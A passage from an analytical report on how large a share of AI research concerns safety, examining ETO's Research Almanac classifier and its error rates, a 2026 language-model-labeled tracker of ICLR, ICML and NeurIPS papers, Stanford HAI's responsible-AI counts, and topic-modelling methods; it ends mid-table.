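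If the AI total grew that much while the safety count stayed fixed, a safety share of 2 percent would fall to about 0.5 percent. The effect would probably be smaller elsewhere, because *PLOS ONE* publishes a lot of quantitative research. Castro-Torres and colleagues also did not check the full-text results for false positives. Papers that merely use AI are a questionable base for a safety share, since many are medical or biological studies that nobody would expect to address AI safety.

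Reading only abstracts also made the use of AI appear to grow faster. Between the period up to 2019 and the years 2020 to 2024, the share of *PLOS ONE* articles using AI roughly quadrupled based on abstracts, from 1.1 to 4.6 percent, but only roughly doubled based on full texts, from 5.6 to 12.4 percent. Castro-Torres and colleagues think researchers have become more likely to mention AI methods recognizably in their abstracts. If so, an AI total based on abstracts would overstate the field's growth, and safety research's share of that total could fall even if safety research kept pace with the field.

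## The Georgetown classifier and the 2 percent figure

ETO's estimate that about 2 percent of AI research concerns safety also depends on titles and abstracts. ETO publishes its safety statistics in the Research Almanac, a website that tracks research on emerging technologies. The statistics come from the classifier that ETO trained on its staff's judgments and ran only on articles already labeled as AI.

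### What the definition covers

ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The reasoning is that a system can do well in the laboratory but badly in use, where it may encounter unfamiliar data, different demands or deliberate attacks.

| Usually counts | Usually does not count |
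|---|---|
| Robustness, including adversarial examples, distributional shift and noisy data | Most research on privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Explainability | Research agendas, and studies of AI safety research itself |
| Unwanted bias in systems or their data | Theory and moral argument about what fairness or ethics should mean |
| Alignment with human values and intentions, including reward specification | Using AI against problems in other fields, such as crime or computer intrusions |
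| Monitoring, control, and testing in the places where people use a system | Most research on public policy |
| Practical measures such as governance and training for users or developers | Articles whose relevance to AI is unclear |

Safety must be an article's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper isn't enough. The connection to safety must also be direct. An article on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but one arguing that AI developers should prefer utilitarian ethics probably wouldn't. The definition also excludes effects on society at large, such as the possibility that widespread use of AI will eventually destabilize some governments.

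ETO calls the definition "broad by design", but it is much broader for engineering than for conceptual work. It covers making an image classifier less sensitive to noise, as well as building systems that work well with people, a subject on which Toner and Acharya found many papers with little connection to safety. But an essay on the dangers of superintelligence might not qualify because it discusses indirect effects or mainly raises questions for future research. Even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could be excluded as a research agenda, since much of it sets out problems for others to solve.

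### Training on 83 imperfect rules

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. They took the articles from the corpus and from conferences, workshops and online collections where safety research was likely to appear. If 2 percent of AI articles concern safety, a random sample of that size would have contained only about 56 safety articles, which is very few for training a classifier.

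Labeling by hand is slow, so ETO used weak supervision to get more training data. In this approach, people write simple rules that label articles automatically, and accept that every rule will sometimes be wrong. Each rule, called a labeling function, can vote "safety" or "not safety", or abstain.

Of the 83 rules in the final set, 69 were based on particular words or patterns in an article's title, abstract or place of publication, or on its publication date. The other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74 percent on a set of articles reserved for developing them.

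One way to combine the votes is to give more weight to the more accurate rules. Suppose two rules that are right 75 and 80 percent of the time vote for "safety", and a third that is right 90 percent of the time votes against. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand and the rules make their mistakes independently, the odds that the article concerns safety are:

(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 1.33

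That is a 57 percent probability, so the article gets a weak label of "safety", even though the best of the three rules gave the opposite label.

In ETO's development set, at least one rule voted on 99 percent of the articles, the average article got about five votes, and the rules contradicted each other on 10.5 percent of articles. ETO then used the rules to label training data from the 2,806 articles and another 15,000 AI articles that nobody had read for this purpose. It trained a logistic regression model on these labels. The model gives each feature of a text a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability.

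The model can learn patterns that the rules don't contain. For example, if articles labeled as safety often include the word "backdoor", the model can treat that word as evidence of safety research even if no rule mentions it.

The model can also learn the rules' biases. ETO used publication year as one of its clues, presumably because safety research is mostly recent. If some rules counted against older articles, the model may have learned to reject articles that use similar vocabulary, and part of the field's measured growth would come from the rules. ETO reports growth of more than 300 percent over five years, which is probably too much for this bias alone to explain.

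The safety classifier may also miss more of the newer research than its test scores suggest, because the field's vocabulary has changed. The safety tag dates from the Almanac's launch in May 2023, and ETO's list of major changes since then includes no retraining of the classifier. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that research on large language models grew by 886 percent between 2019 and 2024. A classifier from early 2023 had few examples of articles on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules.

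### What the test scores measure

ETO tested the classifier on labeled articles it had set aside. Precision was 73.1 percent, recall was 79.8 percent and F1 was 76.3 percent. These are reasonable scores for a subject with unclear boundaries. Aiken and colleagues report similar scores for CSET's cybersecurity classifier, with 80 percent precision and 75 percent recall.

ETO also gives an average of the F1 scores for safety and non-safety articles, which was 82.5 percent. The four scores fit together only if about 31 percent of the test articles concerned safety. For every 1,000 test articles, the results must have looked roughly like this:

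| | About safety | Not about safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 247 | 91 | 338 |
| Not flagged | 62 | 600 | 662 |
| Total | 309 | 691 | 1,000 |

The classifier therefore agreed with the staff's labels on about 85 percent of the articles. Other CSET researchers, who independently labeled 256 of the articles, agreed with the staff's labels only 75 percent of the time. That 75 percent is moderate agreement, because two people who each picked 31 percent of the articles at random would agree 57 percent of the time.

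A model can score higher than the human figure because it learns the habits of the people who made the labels, including how they settle borderline cases. The scores measure how well the classifier reproduces the judgment of ETO's staff. Precision and recall could easily be lower against labels from another group of experts.

The test set was also small. If ETO split the labeled articles in the same proportions as the rest of its data, about 420 of them were in the test set, including about 130 on safety. Precision and recall would then each have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

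### Correcting the count

For the years 2018 to 2023, ETO reports about 45,000 AI safety articles. Multiplying by precision and dividing by recall gives:

45,000 × 0.731 / 0.798 ≈ 41,200

This correction works only if precision is the same across the corpus as in the test set, and it probably isn't.

In the test set, the classifier flagged 91 of 691 non-safety articles, or 13 percent. If it had flagged non-safety articles at the same rate across all AI research, it would have flagged more than 13 percent of AI articles instead of 2 percent. Most AI articles must be easier to reject than the ones in the test set. This makes sense, because an article from a workshop on trustworthy AI looks more like safety research than an article on recognizing handwriting does.

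The false positive rate in the full corpus is therefore much lower than 13 percent, but its exact value is unknown, and small differences in it have large effects. The table assumes that the classifier flags 2 percent of AI articles and finds 79.8 percent of the real safety articles.

| Non-safety AI articles wrongly flagged | Precision | True safety share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.5% |
| 0.55% | 73% | 1.8% |
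| 1% | 51% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 0.6% |

Under ETO's definition, the true share is at most about 2.5 percent and could be well below 2 percent. The upper limit depends on recall, and would rise to 3.3 percent if the classifier found only 60 percent of safety articles in the full corpus, because of new vocabulary or because the AI classifier rejected some of them first.

Outsiders can check the classifier's precision because ETO publishes its tags for every work in OpenAlex, one of the databases behind the corpus, and updates them monthly. By reading 400 randomly chosen articles tagged as safety research, they could estimate precision to within about 5 percentage points.

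Estimating recall would require reading far more articles, because only about four in every 1,000 unflagged AI articles would concern safety if safety research makes up 1.8 percent of all AI articles.

### Three releases of the data

ETO first reported its safety figures in April 2024 and has updated the Almanac's data twice since then. Each release covers six years.

| Period | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share | American authors | Chinese authors |
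|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 1.2 million | 2.5% | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | not given | 2% (as reported) | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 1.85 million | 3% | 21% | 12% |

The AI total for the first period comes from ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Dividing 30,000 by 1.2 million gives 2.5 percent, but ETO reports 2 percent. Both totals are rounded, so the exact share may be slightly below 2.5 percent.

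The totals for the latest period come from the Almanac's country tables. ETO lists 11,829 American safety articles as 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. The same calculation with ETO's table for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles. Allowing for rounding in the percentages, the safety share is between 2.9 and 3.2 percent.

The 2 percent figure is therefore too low for the latest data, at least as the share of articles flagged. Correcting 3 percent with the test scores gives about 2.7 percent, with an upper limit of about 3.8 percent. False positives could still have just as large an effect.

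Safety research seems to have grown somewhat faster than AI research as a whole, since its share rose from 2.5 to 3 percent. But the releases are not fully comparable, because ETO keeps adding older articles and warns that the latest two years may be substantially incomplete. If safety research had grown steadily at the rates in the first two releases, the second would have contained about 40,000 articles. It contained 45,000, so some of the difference may be older research that was missing from the first.

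### Why the American share fell by half

The American share of AI safety articles fell from 40 to 30 to 21 percent in three releases. Much of this drop probably comes from changes in the data rather than a rapid loss of leadership.

ETO counts articles with no recorded country in the worldwide total but not in any country's total. When more articles lack this information, countries' shares of the worldwide total fall even if the research hasn't changed.

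The number of American articles shows that something of this kind happened. In the second release, 30 percent of the 45,000 articles were American, or about 13,500. The third release dropped 2018 and added 2024, and ETO reports that American output was 66 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019. The American total should therefore have risen, but it fell to 11,829.

If American output grew steadily at the rate in the latest table, the new data contain about 10,700 American articles for 2018 to 2023, roughly 2,800 fewer than the old data. If the worldwide total for those years was still 45,000, the American share would have been 24 percent in the new data even if the period had stayed the same. On this rough estimate, changes in the data explain about six of the nine percentage points in the second fall.

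The organization rankings also changed more than a single year would explain. According to ETO, the only non-US institution in the top ten in the second release was Tsinghua University, in fifth place. In the third release, Tsinghua is second, the Chinese Academy of Sciences is third and the Technical University of Munich is ninth.

Several changes could be responsible. On October 16, 2025, ETO updated its data sources and the model that matches authors' affiliations to organizations. Aiken and colleagues listed Web of Science among the corpus's six sources in December 2024, but ETO's current list of five does not include it. ETO describes the new affiliation data as more accurate, which may be true of the affiliations that are recorded even if more articles now have no affiliation at all.

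OpenAlex has also lost some affiliation data. Jahn (2025), in *Decrease in affiliation metadata*, reported that only around 6 percent of Elsevier's 2025 articles had any affiliations listed in the new version of the database. The decline mainly affected articles from 2024 onward, so it can explain only a small part of the change in the Almanac.

Preprints are probably a bigger gap. AI safety research often appears first on arXiv, so missing affiliations for preprints may affect it more than other fields. In 2026, COMET, a project that improves research metadata, announced the first open affiliation data for all of arXiv.

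The Almanac's tables are consistent with this. The ten leading countries' shares add up to 57 percent for AI safety, 69 percent for all AI research and 78 percent for computer vision. Missing affiliations seem a likelier reason for most of the difference than safety research being spread over more countries.

They probably also contributed to the first fall in the United States' share, from 40 to 30 percent. China's share stayed at 12 percent and Europe's went from 19 to 18 percent, so neither gained what the United States lost. Other countries' shares are too small to account for the whole fall. India, where output has grown fastest, has only 4 percent in the latest release.

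Some of the decline is probably real. Between 2019 and 2024, safety output grew by 66 percent in the United States, 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India, according to ETO. All three figures come from the same table in one release, so changes between releases can't explain the gap between them.

The share of a country's AI articles that are about safety is a better basis for comparison, because missing affiliations reduce both the safety count and the total. In the latest data, that share is 4.5 percent for the United States, 3.9 percent for Germany, 3.2 percent for the United Kingdom, 1.5 percent for China and 1.2 percent for India. The first release implies 5.6 percent for the United States and 1.2 percent for China. The American share has fallen by about a fifth.

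### From tagged articles to research clusters

ETO also uses the safety tag to find clusters on its Map of Science, where the default filter selects clusters in which at least 10 percent of articles have the tag. For its April 2024 post, ETO combined the tag with other filters to find especially prominent and fast-growing clusters. Their themes included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

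Toner and Acharya had also found data poisoning and interpretability. Fairness and gender bias were outside their definition but appeared here because the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) used a broader one. None of the five themes is reward learning or alignment, but the map may still have had such clusters, because the filters favored prominent and growing topics and the post gave only highlights. ETO has since replaced those clusters, so the themes may not match groups on the current map.

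The 10 percent threshold can also admit clusters that contain no safety research. The classifier tagged 13 percent of the non-safety articles in its test set as safety research, so a cluster full of articles like those, on trust in automation for example, could pass the threshold. Reading some of a cluster's articles before counting it as a safety topic would help catch such errors.

### How 2 percent traveled

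The news site Semafor got early access to the first figures and reported in April 2024 that safety accounted for "only 2%" of AI research. It also reported that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers and 1 percent of Chinese ones.

Semafor explained that the definition went beyond existential risk, that deciding what counted required judgment, and that companies do not publish all of their safety research. But it did not mention that the data covered only articles with English titles or abstracts, so readers could take the 1 percent as a figure for all Chinese AI research, even though it excluded articles published only in Chinese.

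People can read the same count differently. The article's author noted that 30,000 safety papers sounds like a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on automobile safety were published before the Model T.

*Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*, from the news site DailyAI, also described the share as less than 2 percent. ETO had not said this, and its own totals implied a share above 2 percent.

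*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known policy papers on AI risk, also drew on the estimate. It put safety research at an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications, citing the Almanac and the brief by Toner and Acharya. Acharya was one of the paper's 25 authors.

The two sources for the range measured different things, so the range is not a margin of error around one measurement. Toner and Acharya counted clusters on three technical topics and concluded that the share was below 1 percent. Their figure of 0.8 percent falls within the range only if it is rounded up. The Almanac counts individual articles under a much broader definition. Bengio and colleagues kept the word "estimated" but did not explain the definitions, the restriction to English or the classifier's errors.

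Even so, 1 to 3 percent is a fair summary of what the Almanac's data can support. The range covers most of the values in the error table above and the share of flagged articles in the latest release.

Bengio and colleagues used the 2 percent figure to argue that safety gets too few resources, and they called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of publications and the second is a share of spending. Computing costs can vary widely between safety projects, and a company can spend heavily on safety research that it never publishes.

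### How broad the definition should be

A broad definition suits a public data tool because its users disagree about what AI safety is. ETO wanted to capture a wide range of plausible definitions. Many methods also serve several purposes. For example, a technique for explaining a model's decisions could reveal racial bias in lending or hidden goals in an advanced system. Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with extreme risks, but their research priorities include robustness, interpretability and reducing bias.

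The broad definition also strengthens the claim that safety is a small part of AI research. Even this definition gives a share of 2 or 3 percent, and excluding fairness or explainability could only lower it. Critics therefore can't attribute the small share to a definition that leaves out too much practical work.

The same breadth makes the growth figures hard to interpret. ETO found that safety research grew by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, but all of that growth could have come from explainability and fairness while research on controlling advanced systems barely changed. The total is therefore little help to someone deciding whether to fund research on control. If that research made up 5 percent of the flagged articles, it would be 0.1 percent of AI research.

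Users can't separate research on robustness, explainability, bias and alignment with the safety tag alone, because ETO publishes one true-or-false value per article. A separate tag for each topic would help. ETO recently took a small step in this direction by adding Almanac pages on adversarial machine learning and on AI and information privacy.

With separate tags, people who worry mostly about catastrophic risks could remove the work on bias or noisy images, but they would still be missing research agendas, most policy research and many conceptual papers. To count those, ETO would have to change its definition and have people label articles again.

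## A language model reads every paper at three conferences

In 2026, another group released a public tracker that assigns every safety paper to a topic, whereas ETO uses a single safety tag. The tracker covers the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The 8.3 percent estimate comes from this tracker.

### How the model labeled the papers

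The group gave each paper's title and abstract to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model put the paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning misalignment and the risks of frontier (most advanced) systems
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored it on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety.

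"Safety" is narrower here than in most of the other studies. ETO's definition includes bias and explainability, but the tracker has separate classes for them. The group admits that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy. Interpretability counts as safety and explainability doesn't, and this boundary is probably the hardest to draw because both concern why a model produces its outputs.

The group published its prompts, rubric and data, and its website shows the model's reasoning for every safety paper. This makes individual decisions easier to inspect than those of ETO's classifier. But the write-up reports no precision, recall or rate of agreement with human readers. The group revised the prompt until the results fit its own criteria, so that fit is not an independent test.

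| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| **All years** | **2,328** | **55,794** | **4.2%** |

The safety share rose about 25-fold in seven years. The missing NeurIPS papers probably don't distort the 2026 figure much, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

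Most of the gap between 8.3 percent and ETO's 2 or 3 percent arises because the figures cover different years. From 2019 to 2024, the period of ETO's latest release, 585 of the tracker's 31,566 papers, or 1.9 percent, were safety papers. ETO's classifier flagged about 3 percent of AI articles for the same years. The tracker's share is lower, as its narrower definition would suggest.

### The largest topics

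| Subdomain | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check) | 164 | 7% |
| The other 11 subdomains | 267 | 11% |

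The two largest topics, alignment training and interpretability, have uses beyond safety. Training a model on human preferences can make it less dangerous or just more helpful, and an abstract may not show which goal the researchers had. Excluding alignment training would lower the share for all years from 4.2 to 3.4 percent, and excluding interpretability as well would lower it to 2.2 percent.

The seven-point scores could support a stricter count, but the headline figure includes every paper in the safety class. The group also considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk and found that language models judged this poorly.

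According to the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. By contrast, *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the combined share of robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling grew from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, which is theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent.

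Both counts are small in the early years, so classifying a few borderline papers differently could change which topic came first. The tracker has only 26 safety papers for 2020, and the percentages in *Whose Safety?* are consistent with 19 and 6 papers out of 34.

### How much of the rise is new research

The 25-fold figure depends on the nine papers from 2019. If the model missed some safety papers from that year but the 2026 count is right, the rise shrinks quickly:

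| True number of safety papers in 2019 | Share in 2019 | Rise by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.3% | 25-fold |
| 27 | 1% | 8-fold |
| 54 | 2% | 4-fold |
| 108 | 4% | 2-fold |

Missing 18 papers out of 2,701 would be enough to cut the rise to a third of its reported size.

The model may well have left out older work, because the group wrote its categories in 2026 and several of them, such as scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations, describe concerns about recent language models. A 2019 paper about a small change to an image that fools a classifier would fit them less well than a 2025 paper about a prompt that tricks a chatbot, although both study how an attacker can make an AI system misbehave. If the model counts only the second kind of paper, part of the rise comes from researchers applying an old concern to new systems.

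The tracker has 66 safety papers for 2019 to 2021. Toner and Acharya's main cluster on adversarial examples held 4,406 papers from all venues, most published in the few years before 2021. The three conferences were among the obvious places to publish such work, so the model probably put many papers on adversarial examples in a class other than safety.

Authors may also describe similar work differently now. Someone with a new training method has more reason to mention "alignment" in an abstract in 2026 than in 2019, and the model's only input was the title and abstract.

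The evidence for the recent part of the rise is stronger. The share doubled between 2024 and 2026, when chatbots were already common and the vocabulary had changed less. An independent count also shows a jump between 2023 and 2024.

### Stanford's count of responsible AI papers

That count comes from Stanford HAI, which tracks "responsible AI" papers at the same three conferences, the general AI conference AAAI, and two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, FAccT and AIES. HAI's responsible AI category includes privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety.

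According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the team searched for papers containing keywords such as "algorithmic fairness", "differential privacy", "interpretability" and "adversarial attack". People checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest from their titles and abstracts. A paper can count under more than one topic.

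| Year | Tracker: safety | Stanford: security and safety | Stanford: all responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 162 | 329 |
| 2021 | 31 | 215 | 644 |
| 2023 | 101 | 276 | 992 |
| 2024 | 370 | 521 | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 744 | 641 | 1,521 |
| Growth, 2019 to 2025 | 83-fold | 4-fold | 4.6-fold |

In 2019 Stanford's security and safety count was 18 times the tracker's. By 2025 the tracker's count was larger, even though the tracker covers only three of the six conferences, so the difference in coverage can't explain the reversal.

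The two counts are probably biased in opposite directions. Stanford's keywords include "attacks", "cybersecurity" and "fraud detection", which were already common in 2019, but omit "alignment", "human feedback" and "oversight". The list is the same in the 2025 and 2026 editions. It would miss many papers on alignment training, the tracker's second-largest topic, and so understate recent growth. The tracker's categories fit recent papers best, so they probably overstate that growth.

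Responsible AI papers made up about 8 percent of accepted papers at each of the three conferences in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes this share as flat since 2019. The number of such papers has therefore grown mostly because the conferences have grown.

The two counts can also give a rough share under a broader definition. The tracker's write-up gives no totals for its fairness and explainability classes, although anyone should be able to add them up from its data files. In 2025, the tracker's safety papers were 6.1 percent of all papers at the three conferences, and Stanford's responsible AI papers were about 7.8 percent. Together they cover at least about 7.8 percent of papers, which would be the share if Stanford's set contained all of the tracker's, and less than about 13.9 percent, because some papers appear in both counts.

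The same calculation for 2019 gives about 8 percent either way, because the tracker adds at most nine papers. Between 2019 and 2025, the share rose by less than 75 percent under this broader definition, compared with 18-fold under the tracker's narrower one.

*Brainrot* (2026) supports the lower growth figure. It covers the three conferences and those of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which focus on language. It counted about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9 percent of all papers, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12 percent. The tracker's shares for those years are 1.0 and 6.1 percent. The most common safety topic in *Brainrot* was "information hazards", so its definition of safety was evidently broader than the tracker's.

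The 25-fold rise is best understood as growth in one kind of safety research, on misalignment and frontier models. It does not mean that machine learning researchers paid almost no attention to AI's harms and failures in 2019.

### Problems with the Stanford series

The specialist conferences in Stanford's data offer a rough check on recall. The keyword search classified only 67 percent of FAccT papers as responsible AI in 2025, although the conference is about fairness, accountability and transparency, and only 55 percent of AIES papers. Some of the remaining papers may concern other subjects, but the keywords probably missed many relevant ones. If the search also found only 67 percent of relevant papers at the general conferences, and made no false matches, the true share of responsible AI papers there would be about 12 percent instead of 8.

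The method also changed between editions. Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, reports that people checked all the papers by hand. The 2026 edition keeps the same totals for earlier years, so the 19 percent increase from 2024 to 2025 appears to compare a hand-checked count with one checked mostly by a language model.

The country figures are another reason for caution. For 2024, Reuel gave 669 American papers and 268 Chinese ones. Stanford HAI now gives 788 and 322 for that year, with the same worldwide total. For 2025, it reports 394 American papers and 812 Chinese ones. Stanford HAI calls this reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. China may well have overtaken the United States, but American output seems unlikely to have really halved in one year, particularly since the method changed at the same time.

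### What hand-labeling could settle

People could estimate how many early safety papers the tracker missed by reading a random sample of the papers it rejected. The model put 35 of the 6,370 papers from 2019 and 2020 in the safety class. If the true share was 2 percent, it missed about 92, and a random sample of 1,000 rejected papers would contain about 15 of them. If readers found none in the sample, the model very likely missed fewer than 20, and most of the reported rise would remain.

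The readers would need a definition that doesn't depend on the kind of system. They could ask, for example, whether a paper's main purpose is to prevent a model from acting against its designers' intentions or failing under attack. They should also label some papers from 2025 and 2026 using the same definition, with the dates removed, because the model may count too many recent papers as safety research.

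At least two people should label each paper. CSET researchers agreed with ETO's staff on only 75 percent of articles, so a single reader's labels would be a weak standard. Running a second language model on all the papers would be cheaper, but the two models could agree and still share a bias toward recent vocabulary.

### Topics that seem neglected

Several topics are almost missing from the tracker:

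| Subdomain | Papers, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned) | 9 |
| Model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it) | 5 |
| Biorisk | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

Control and model organisms have few papers partly because each paper has only one subdomain. A paper about using one model to watch another for sabotage could belong under control or monitoring, and one about training a model to deceive could belong under model organisms or scheming and deception. But if all 53 monitoring papers also concerned control, control would have only 62 papers, or 2.7 percent of the total. Adding all 34 papers on scheming and deception to model organisms would give 39. Both topics would still be small at the three conferences unless larger subdomains contain many more such papers.

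AI welfare could be undercounted at an earlier step. The model may choose ethics as the category for a paper about whether AI systems can be harmed, and the paper would then never reach the safety subdomains.

A bigger limitation is that the tracker covers only three conferences, which leaves out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, company reports and forum posts. The three conferences accept roughly 20 to 30 percent of submissions, so nine accepted papers on control could have come from 30 to 45 submissions. Company researchers may not submit their work at all if a report on the company's website reaches the people they want to inform.

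Venue affects which topics look important in ethics research. *Whose Safety?* found that privacy accounts for about 22 percent of ethics papers overall but almost half of those at NeurIPS and ICML. Governance, participation and accountability are common subjects at FAccT and AIES but rare at machine learning conferences. Someone who looked only at NeurIPS and ICML could wrongly conclude that ethics researchers neglect governance. The tracker's count of 26 papers on policy and governance is equally poor evidence that safety researchers neglect the subject.

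*Brainrot* found only 10 papers about deskilling, addiction and similar threats among 18,000 from 2025, but psychologists and education researchers who study these problems would often publish outside the three conferences.

A wider corpus would help. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 safety papers. Its developer collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, then had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read about 3,000 that it confidently judged to be safety research. The database now has nearly 4,000 papers, while the tracker has 2,319 since 2020. Even if the database included all of those, more than 40 percent of its papers would come from outside the three conferences.

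That database underrepresents blog posts and work that isn't on arXiv, and the original 350 papers influence which topics it can include. It also favors recent work, because a paper from 2020 could cite only the starting papers that already existed. It is therefore better for finding research than for measuring growth.

*The Guardrail*, a website that uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to select and tag new safety papers from arXiv each day, could provide a more direct test. Its developer used the same tags for papers from NeurIPS and ICLR in 2025. If control were much more common among the preprints than among the conference papers, its near absence from the tracker would probably be due more to which papers appear at conferences than to a lack of control research in the field.

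### Organizations and funders

The group also searched the full text of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed connection to a name on the list.

The ranking of organizations depends on how the group assigned credit. When it credited each paper to the one organization that seemed to have led it, the top three were MATS, a fellowship program for safety researchers, with 48 papers; Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46; and Google DeepMind, with 42. When it counted every affiliation, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The first ranking favors nonprofits and universities, because the group credited companies only when their own staff led the paper but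 was more lenient with other organizations. The group says this inflated Mila's total.

Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. These counts don't measure how much money each funder gave, and a funder that supports an organization's general budget may not be mentioned in the papers its money helped produce.

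The share of safety papers connected to the listed organizations fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16 percent) in 2026. The group estimates that it missed about 10 percent of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 percent. It concludes that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations.

This is probably true for recent years, since 84 percent of the 2026 papers have no recorded connection. The size of the decline is less certain. If the model classified early papers as safety research mainly when they used the language of safety organizations, it would have left out university research on robustness and made those organizations look more dominant in 2019 than they were.

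## Topic models and text clusters of alignment writing

The conference tracker sorted papers into 17 subdomains that people had defined beforehand, so it could not reveal a topic missing from the list. Topic models and text clustering derive topics from the texts themselves. They also work without citations, so they can sort forum posts as well as papers.

### Documents as mixtures of topics

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). It treats a topic as a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a document as a mixture of topics. The probability that any given word in a document is w is:

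P(w) = Σ θ(k) × φ(k,w)

The sum runs over all topics, where θ(k) is topic k's share of the document and φ(k,w) is the probability of word w within that topic. Suppose "reward" makes up 4 percent of the words in a topic about reinforcement learning and 0.5 percent in a topic about ethics. If a paper is 70 percent reinforcement learning and 30 percent ethics, about 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.95 percent of its words should be "reward".

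Researchers give a topic-modeling algorithm only the word counts, not the word order. The algorithm searches for topics and mixtures of topics that would make those counts likely. People then read each topic's most probable words and give the topic a name.

The most important setting is the number of topics, which researchers choose in advance. Two other settings control how many topics a typical document contains and how many words a typical topic draws on. Fitting the model usually starts from random values, so two runs can produce somewhat different topics.

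*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) describes LDA and keyword lists as complementary. LDA can find themes that nobody thought to look for, while a fixed keyword list gives labels that are easier to interpret and compare across conferences.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) used a related method, non-negative matrix factorization, on the abstracts of alignment papers. The method starts with a table that has a row for each abstract and a column for each term. A term gets a high weight in an abstract's row if it is common in that abstract but rare in the others. The method then approximates this table with two smaller ones, one linking abstracts to topics and the other linking topics to terms.

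Here too, the researchers set the number of topics. They dropped terms that appeared in only one abstract or in more than 90 percent of them, and kept at most 4,000 words and two-word phrases. They then assigned each abstract to its strongest topic, which makes counting easy but treats an abstract split 51 to 49 between two topics the same as one split 95 to 5.

The corpus had 497 alignment papers, 206 purely technical and 291 that also dealt with social questions. Annotators labeled each paper by its target, meaning what AI should be aligned with. They found no clear target in 69 papers and labeled 62 with safety as a target. A topic model groups papers by the words they share, so it would probably not have found the 69, which are alike in lacking a clear target rather than in their wording.

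### Grouping texts by meaning

BERTopic, a software package, groups texts by their embeddings instead of their word counts. *Decoding Funded Research* (2025) describes the usual steps:

1. **Embedding.** A language model produces an embedding of each text, usually several hundred numbers long.
2. **Reduction.** An algorithm called UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbors, then arranges the texts in fewer dimensions so that linked texts stay close together.
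3. **Clustering.** An algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for dense groups. It gradually increases the distance at which two texts count as connected, so that small groups form and then merge, and it keeps groups that persist over a wide range of distances. It labels texts in sparse areas as noise and leaves them out.
4. **Naming.** The program scores the words in each cluster and lists the most distinctive ones.

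A word's score is its count in the cluster multiplied by log(1 + A/f), where f is its count across all clusters and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 10,000. If "reward" appears 200 times in a cluster and 250 times overall, it scores 743. If "model" appears 300 times in the cluster but 10,000 times overall, it scores 208, so "reward" is the better name for the cluster.

The first three steps all have settings that affect the clusters:

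| Step | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Language model | Changes which texts count as similar |
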